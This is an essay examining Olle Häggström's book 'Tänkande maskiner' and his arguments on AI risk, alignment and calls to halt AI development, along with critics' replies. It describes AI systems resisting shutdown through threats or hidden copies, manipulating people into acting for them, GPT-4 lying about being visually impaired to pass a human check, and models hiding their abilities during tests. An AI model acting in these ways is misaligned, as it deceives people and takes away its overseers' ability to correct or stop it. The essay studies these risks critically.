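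In the afterword, Häggström treats a breakthrough in the 2020s as a serious possibility but does not predict one. A trend that held for six years is a good reason to take that view. The trend is also compatible with Cotra's median of 2040, because AI could manage week-long programming tasks by 2028 and still need many more years to change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

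## Why advanced AI could escape human control

In chapters 6 and 7 of *Tänkande maskiner*, Häggström argues that a machine able to compete with people for power would probably have a reason to do so, almost regardless of what its makers had asked of it. He takes the core of the argument from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who published it in 2008, and from Bostrom, who developed it in 2012 and 2014.

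They distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. Someone who saves money only to buy a house has saving as an instrumental goal. A "goal" here is simply an outcome that a system acts to bring about, so the theory also covers machines without feelings. The argument has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI will have some final goal.
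2. Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. If it is true, we can't count on a clever machine to be kind.
3. Some instrumental goals help with nearly every final goal. They include staying in operation, improving oneself, acquiring resources and keeping one's final goal unchanged. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
4. It is very hard to state a final goal that would still be good for us if a far more capable agent pursued it to the limit.

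If all four hold, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to resist correction and to take things that we need.

Bostrom's standard example is an AI with the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A more intelligent machine would make more of them, so the AI improves itself. It acquires metal and energy because paperclips require both, and it stops people from switching it off because it could then make no more. Eventually it turns the whole planet, including the people, into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who largely founded alignment research in the 2000s, wrote that such an AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you consist of atoms it can use for something else. When the science writer Michael Shermer objected in 2017 that computers lack the aggression to wipe out humanity, Häggström replied that by the same reasoning, a heat-seeking missile would be harmless.

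The first premise is open to question. Bergström doubts that ordinary intelligent people have any final goals, and adds that if they do, they seem to change them rather freely. Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, calls the theory tentative and counts the messiness of human motivation among four challenges to it. But Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, still consider the theory the best guide we have and more or less the only one.

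Critics have also attacked the third premise. A draft paper, *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that rationality favours only some of the means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that this "at best weakly" supports his prediction of catastrophe. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems on the subject face five challenges. More generally, a means can be useful without being worth pursuing. A program with the goal of finishing one calculation by Friday would gain very little from controlling the world's power stations. The premise is most convincing for goals with no upper limit, and for systems that plan far ahead and can act in many ways.

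### Goals that are slightly wrong

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that we must make sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want, and not a colourful imitation of it. Häggström discusses this difficulty using Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a hospital that has to shorten its waiting list can make the list harder to join instead of treating patients faster.

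A faulty goal can be useful to a weak machine's owners but disastrous when given to a strong machine. Suppose that society divides 100 units of resources between paperclips, *p*, and everything else, 100 − *p*, and that welfare is √(*p*(100 − *p*)). The best split is 50–50, which gives a welfare of 50. We start at *p* = 20, where welfare is 40, and tell a machine to raise *p*. If it can move only ten units, *p* rises to 30 and welfare to about 46, with no sign that the goal is faulty. If it can move 80 units, *p* rises to 100 and welfare falls to zero.

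Pinker thinks the problem is easy to avoid. At the European Parliament in 2017, he advised, "Don't build such stupid systems!" He later wrote that nobody would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. He also asked why anyone would program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Häggström found this annoying because he had explained about 20 minutes earlier that nobody needs to, since self-preservation helps with almost any goal.

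Pinker is surely right about the paperclips, but they stand in for goals that sound sensible and leave something out. He could reply that engineers usually find such omissions in testing and correct them. Häggström, like Tegmark, answers that people learned to handle fire and cars by making mistakes, and that we can't do this if the first mistake ends the world. A lot therefore depends on whether smaller failures will come first and resemble the big one closely enough for us to learn from them.

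A well-chosen goal may not be enough either. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model will deviate systematically from its objective, however well its developers state it. The model can only approximate the ideal solution, it learns from limited data, and its training stops short of the optimum. Pinker's advice doesn't help with these errors, though they may be too small to matter.

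### Orders and the plug

Bergström objects that a robot takes no initiatives and only obeys the orders in its program. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could choose a move that nobody had played before, but it probably couldn't have thought of poisoning Kasparov's coffee. But a language model's behaviour comes from a training procedure that developers write, not from line-by-line instructions. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI arranged a test in which the model had to get past a web page's check that visitors are human. GPT-4 offered a person money for help. When the person jokingly asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be visually impaired.

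An obedient AI could also be dangerous if its orders are flawed. Husfeldt (2015), writing about Bostrom in the journal *Filosofisk tidskrift*, explains that even a compliant superintelligent servant with no wishes of its own would be terrible, because it could carry out its task in an absurd way.

Bergström also defends the common view that we could simply switch off a superintelligence. Häggström had suggested in *Here Be Dragons* that it could prevent this by threatening terrible punishments. Bergström answers that the threats are empty once the machine is off, and that a guard can control a prisoner much more intelligent than himself. But the threats are not empty if the machine has arranged for something to happen after it is switched off, or if copies of it are running elsewhere. The prison comparison is better, but guards don't depend on their prisoners. A company that lets an AI run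 its accounts, software and deliveries would lose a great deal by switching it off, and would first have to notice that it should. Häggström doesn't think confining a dangerous AI would be enough either.

### Would a clever machine discover morality?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that a machine must surpass us in every field that matters, including ethics, to be out of human control. It would then see that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal. Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that understanding a moral claim is different from caring about it. An AI with the final goal of winning at Go could work out that killing all humans violates the Ten Commandments, and do it anyway.

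In an exchange included in *Tänkande maskiner*, the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asks Häggström why the paperclip machine couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answers that the machine needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its goal. He does allow for exceptions. For example, a stronger AI could threaten to smash the machine and every paperclip it comes across, but offer to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, the size of the mountain Kebnekaise, if the machine changes its goal. The machine would then agree, because changing its goal would lead to more paperclips.

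Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal of this kind is possible. That assumption could fail if three claims were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that any such agent who knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. If the first had a 50 per cent chance of being true, and each of the others had a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be 12.5 per cent. The third looks especially doubtful, since many intelligent people do things they believe to be wrong.

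Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality might not be safe for us. Bostrom points out that if the true morality were to maximise pleasure, the superintelligence should rebuild matter, including our brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order but gives it some probability, so he thinks it lowers the risk without removing it. In 2021 he put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next 100 years at roughly 10 per cent.

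### Power through words

In the afterword to Fri Tanke's 2023 edition, Häggström argues that a language model could take power without armed robots, even if it can only produce text. It could get people to act for it through bribes, threats or manipulation too subtle for them to notice. He added in Lund that people today exercise much of their power through language.

Häggström gives some early examples of AI manipulation. In June 2022 Google's model LaMDA convinced Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, that it was conscious and suffered from being shut in. Lemoine put it in touch with a lawyer, and he later lost his job. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Sydney told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife, which he did not do. Häggström considers such cases mostly isolated and harmless, but he suspects that beyond some threshold models could manipulate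 people systematically.

An AI system that talks to 100 million people and persuades one in 100,000 to help it would have 1,000 helpers. That is enough to run errands, but governing a country would be harder, because a leader's orders work only as long as soldiers, officials and banks expect one another to obey. People would also warn each other, and might have other AI systems on their side. An AI without a body could act in the physical world by persuading people, but this does not explain how it would defeat organised resistance.

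In Lund, Häggström also described "gradual disempowerment", in which companies that keep people in charge of decisions lose out to companies that don't. AI could end up running most of society this way without having to escape human control or deceive anyone.

### Russell's three principles

In the first edition Häggström set most hope on Russell's plan for alignment. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of Russell's 2019 book, quotes his view that machines are beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve our objectives. The reviewer finds this definition confusing, but the plan itself rests on three fairly clear principles:

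1. The machine's aim is to satisfy human preferences, not any of its own.
2. It does not fully know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them only by observing human behaviour.

The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a plan being worth +10 to us and 0.4 to it being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the machine lets us inspect the plan first, and we block the plan if it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the machine does better by leaving the off switch alone.

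By 2023 Häggström doubted that Russell's approach differs from the old method of giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise. One can still describe Russell's machine as having the fixed objective of making the world match the preferences in human brains, with a penalty for getting at those preferences by forbidden means such as surgery. The difficulty of stating an objective correctly could then return.

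This redescription seems correct, but it doesn't remove the benefit in the example, which comes from what the machine doesn't know. I would be more worried about what happens as the machine becomes surer of itself. -->

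## After publication: Swedish responses and a changed view on halting AI

Reviews of *Tänkande maskiner* are scarce. An online search found none in the newspapers Dagens Nyheter, Svenska Dagbladet, Göteborgs-Posten and Sydsvenskan or the magazines Forskning & Framsteg and Folkvett, though some may exist in print archives or behind paywalls. The journal *Filosofisk tidskrift* apparently never reviewed it either, although Bergström (2016) had called Häggström's earlier book, *Here Be Dragons*, well written and thought-provoking in that journal. Häggström's blog quotes the reviewers Fleischer and Dubhashi, but he chose which reviews to quote.

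Staron, a professor of software engineering, recommended the book as summer reading on his University of Gothenburg blog. He called the examples and the research behind them solid, and noted that the book covers legislation and the nature of understanding as well as technology. His post is a few sentences long and contains no criticism. The most detailed critical response is Gärdenfors's 2024 essay. In a review of a book by Gärdenfors, Bergström (2025) named Häggström, Bostrom and Tegmark as the people who had presented ideas about superintelligence in Swedish.

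Häggström still refers readers to the book. In *With great power comes great responsibility* (Häggström, 2025), a post from August 2025, he wrote that he had argued at greatest length about the leading AI companies in "my latest book", by which he almost certainly meant the 2023 edition of *Tänkande maskiner*. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), the manuscript that the post announced, cites only one of his books, *Here Be Dragons*, which came out five years before Anthropic existed. In *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"*, he calls the AI chapter of *Here Be Dragons* very much out of date. He recommends *Our AI future and the need to stop the bear*, from February 2025, as a better overview of his present views.

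### Debates in the Swedish press

Häggström's public debates in 2023 were mostly about language models and the companies behind them, and only indirectly about the book. In spring 2023 Mathias Sundin, a technology enthusiast and former member of parliament, replied to him in the newspaper Aftonbladet that GPT-4 could not think and was not intelligent, "not even a little". In the afterword to Fri Tanke's 2023 edition, Häggström treats this as an example of a common line of thought, that the intelligence is fake and so there is nothing to worry about. He replied mainly with the Louvre puzzle. Even if Sundin were right, it would not follow that machines are harmless, just as it does not follow from Searle's argument.

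The mathematician David Sumpter, whom Häggström had already answered in 2016, took the sceptical side in another debate with him in 2023. Häggström asked, in effect, what "secret sauce" human thinking contains that machines can't have. He says he was more restrained in the debate than in the afterword, where he suggests that the ingredient sceptics think machines lack is almost supernatural.

Some of his opponents made the same accusation against people who worry about AI. In 2023 Dubhashi wrote of fantasy and "magical thinking", and that August the philosopher of religion Johan Eddebo wrote in Dagens Nyheter of gnomes, trolls, miracles and spirits. Häggström replied that the description fits the sceptics better. These exchanges don't settle the disagreement. For that, the sceptics would need to name an ability that machines need to take power but can't acquire, and Häggström would need to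 explain how a persuasive machine could defeat organised resistance.

Other critics think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The journal *Nature* made this claim in an editorial in summer 2023. Häggström objects that the editorial gives no argument for ignoring the larger risk and simply assumes that it doesn't exist. In *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety*, he attributes the conflict between the two fields mostly to misunderstandings, including the idea that they compete for a fixed pool of attention and money. He wants them to join forces against the "accelerationists", who want faster AI development. He found some encouragement in a US Senate hearing in September 2024, where by his count two witnesses came from each field, and all four emphasised what they agreed on, including the need for regulation.

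### From steering to braking

In chapter 7 of the first edition, Häggström called the wish to pull the emergency brake on AI development understandable but completely unrealistic, given AI's momentum and economic potential. In chapter 11 he warned that anyone who argued for a halt would be more or less alone against a whole world. His advice was to accept that development would continue and look for ways to influence its direction. His reasons were practical, and he said he was not at all certain that the benefits of further development outweighed the risks.

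The same chapter also gives a reason to think that steering would be difficult too. If the first company to build a powerful system can dominate the market, every company has a reason to cut back on safety work that would slow it down. In the afterword, Häggström applies this to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All three say they want AI to benefit humanity, but he doesn't think good intentions make them immune to the pressure. He also criticises Meta for releasing its model Llama 2 openly in July 2023, because that opened the race to still more developers.

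Good intentions may even have made the race worse. In Häggström's account, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for everyone's benefit. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group thought humanity would be safer if it created superintelligence first, and each added another competitor.

Häggström began to reconsider during 2022. Stopping development still looked enormously difficult to him, but so did solving alignment in time. Since humanity had to manage at least one, he thought it irrational to dismiss either as too hard. He first raised the idea of an emergency brake publicly in a YouTube lecture on 16 December 2022. A week later the researcher Katja Grace published a long essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and he became less nervous about looking like a Luddite.

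Häggström could change his mind without becoming more optimistic about a halt, because a halt is more valuable when alignment is less likely to succeed. Suppose that a campaign to stop AI has a 5 per cent chance of success, and that a halt matters only if alignment would otherwise fail. If alignment has an 80 per cent chance of success, the campaign adds 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point, to our chance of survival. If alignment has only a 20 per cent chance, the campaign adds 0.05 × 0.8, or four points, though it is no more likely to succeed. This calculation assumes that the two chances are independent and that a halt lasts. Häggström mainly hopes to gain time, however, and a temporary halt helps only if researchers use that time to solve alignment.

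By the following spring, Häggström was openly rejecting his old advice, and he explained his new position in *OpenAI and the Manhattan project* (Häggström, 2023) and other blog posts that March. On 1 March he translated the passage from chapter 11 into English, called it "misguided", and only then revealed that he had written it. He still considered legislating against AI development precarious because countries compete with each other, but he no longer thought we could risk dropping the idea.

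Häggström was debating OpenAI's part in the race in the pages of Göteborgs-Posten when, on 24 February, the company published a plan for developing AGI carefully. He borrowed the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. The promise sounds good but lets the company carry on as before until some unspecified date.

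### The two open letters

On 22 March 2023, about a week after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful models. More than 10,000 people signed it, including Russell, Tegmark, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Häggström. In the afterword, Häggström says that most signatories, himself included, realised that the proposal was neither realistic nor sufficient. He says the letter's real purpose was to draw attention to the risks, and that it did so beyond expectations. This defence is slightly awkward, because readers could reasonably assume that the signatories wanted what they asked for.

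Yudkowsky replied in Time that six months was far too little, and that governments should make the moratorium permanent and back it with military force. Häggström agreed that the letter's proposal was insufficient. In the afterword he says some form of state intervention will probably be necessary, but does not endorse using military force.

The Center for AI Safety, a Californian organisation, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Häggström signed this too, and writes that it could summarise the most important thing he wants to say in the book. The first five signatories were Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

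These names make it hard to claim that only people ignorant of AI worry about extinction. But the signatures don't show support for a halt, and the three company heads kept building larger models. Some critics suspected the executives of using a distant danger to distract politicians from more important questions. Häggström calls this a far-fetched conspiracy theory, but he agrees that commercial incentives drive the companies to take unacceptable risks. He therefore ends the afterword by calling for strong global public pressure on the companies and political leaders to stop gambling with everyone's lives.

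For a while, governments seemed to be listening. In one week in autumn 2023, President Biden issued an order on AI safety, and the EU, the United States, China, India and others signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm. Häggström thought the two letters had played a significant part in this, but pointed out that neither the order nor the declaration was binding regulation. But at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Häggström called the meeting a low point in the global discussion.

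### The case against a pause

Some opponents of a pause take the dangers seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the report *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Häggström (2025), in *Recommending the AI 2027 report by Kokotajlo and collaborators*, says Aschenbrenner's report was his standard reference for scenarios for the next ten months. But he disagrees with its advice that the United States should move towards AGI as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner thinks the Chinese Communist Party will hold back only if a clearly superior America forces it to.

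Häggström replied that Aschenbrenner did not explain well enough why he was optimistic about alignment but extremely pessimistic about international agreement. He finds this pessimism especially dangerous because it can be self-fulfilling. A country that expects others to race has less reason to hold back. The technical difficulty of alignment, by contrast, depends much less on what people believe about it.

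Whether he is right depends on what a company gains by racing alone. Suppose that two companies each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If a company believes that its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 4*q* and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q*. It should hold back if *q* is above two-thirds, so expecting a race can cause one. But if racing alone is worth 5, racing is better however much a company trusts its rival. A penalty of 2 for racing would remove that advantage, because racing would then bring 3 if the rival holds back and 0 if it races, compared with 4 and 0 for holding back. In his 2025 manuscript, Häggström compares the companies' behaviour to constant defection in a prisoner's dilemma, which is the version where racing alone is worth 5. On his own account, then, they need enforceable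 rules more than encouragement.

Supporters of continued development also argue that AI could help with alignment. In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to build an AI that could do alignment research better than people. A pause on advanced systems could delay such help. Häggström welcomed the company's admission that its existing methods would not be enough for superintelligence, but he called the plan a leap into the dark. An AI good enough at alignment research may also be good enough to speed up AI development in general. The project's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024.

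The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a different argument, that doing without advanced AI is also risky because AI might save us from the many other threats to humanity. He would therefore not call for a halt if continued development had less than a 2 per cent chance of causing extinction. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter".

### Risk without permission

Häggström replies to such arguments most fully in his August 2025 manuscript. He begins with a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump the car across a bridge that is opening, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was then about to release GPT-5. Unlike the driver, he had not asked the eight billion people whose lives, in Häggström's view, he might be risking.

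Decker objects in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that we all put others at risk without asking. A driver might run someone over, and anyone who talks to another person might give them the flu. Häggström accepts this and grants that even crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He would not object to GPT-5 if its probability of ending civilisation were 10^−30. He and Decker agree that imposing a risk isn't wrong in itself, so the remaining question is how large the risk is.

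At a probability of one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 8 × 10^9 × 10^−6 = 8,000. Häggström takes this figure seriously but hesitates to rely on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. He also declines to add the lives of future generations. He still has a lot of sympathy for the argument for counting them, which he discussed in *Here Be Dragons*, but now considers it an impractical detour when AI might, by 2030, kill people who are alive today.

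He doesn't need it if the risk is as high as he thinks. He now puts the risk well into double-digit percentages, whereas in 2021 he put it at roughly 10 per cent over a century. He doesn't derive the new figure, and elsewhere in the manuscript he says that no reliable estimates exist of the risk from releasing new models. He responds that developers should have to prove that the risk is small before they release anything.

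He also warns against applying a limit such as Aaronson's to one model at a time. If every release has an independent 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*, which falls below one half at the 35th. This result depends heavily on independence. If there is instead a 2 per cent chance that the whole approach is deadly, and otherwise every release is safe, the total risk stays at 2 per cent. Aaronson's limit applies to AI development as a whole, so it avoids the problem.

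Häggström's demand for proof draws on his own field, statistics. In January 2024 OpenAI reported an experiment in which 50 biology students and 50 experts attempted tasks relevant to making biological weapons. Those given GPT-4 as well as the internet did somewhat better than those with only the internet, but OpenAI put much weight on whether the difference was statistically significant. Häggström objected that a significance test mainly guards against reporting an effect that isn't there. In a safety test the worse mistake is to miss a real danger, and a small experiment can easily miss one. He also worried that the study might teach a future terrorist something useful.

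More testing would not satisfy him, for three reasons. Testers can't try every situation that a released model will meet. A model clever enough to recognise a test could hide its abilities. And the company has to run the model to test it, which already exposes the staff to whatever it can do. The argument supports caution about very capable systems, but perhaps no advanced model could meet its standard.

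Häggström doesn't think permission has to come from every individual, because giving each person a veto would block nearly every large project. He wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know enough to judge it. He then calls for "fierce regulation", first in the United States and soon afterwards in binding international agreements. In Lund in May 2025, he had described the aim more narrowly, as an emergency brake on the most powerful systems to give alignment research time to catch up. Both texts rely on polls that he reads as showing broad public opposition to superintelligence. But people give up nothing by answering a poll, and their opposition may weaken once a halt means giving up products or income.

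His treatment of China is the least developed part of his case. In 2023 he expected Chinese companies to lack the resources to overtake the American ones for at least the next few years. In the 2025 manuscript he adds that Chinese leaders are hardly more eager than American ones to destroy the world. That is surely true, but a government could join the race because it thought the danger was small. An agreement would also need a way for each side to check that the other was keeping it, and the manuscript explicitly leaves such questions aside.

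In November 2025 Häggström started his second blog, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, which has a narrower focus on AI risk, to reach new readers. In April 2026 he asked there whether Anthropic's decision to withhold a new model it considered too dangerous meant that we were "out of the woods", and in May he set out a "trichotomy" of how humanity could survive the crisis. In June he wrote about Europe's future after the suspension of Anthropic's models Fable and Mythos. He described the suspension as a wake-up call for those, including himself, who had paid too little attention to AI geopolitics.
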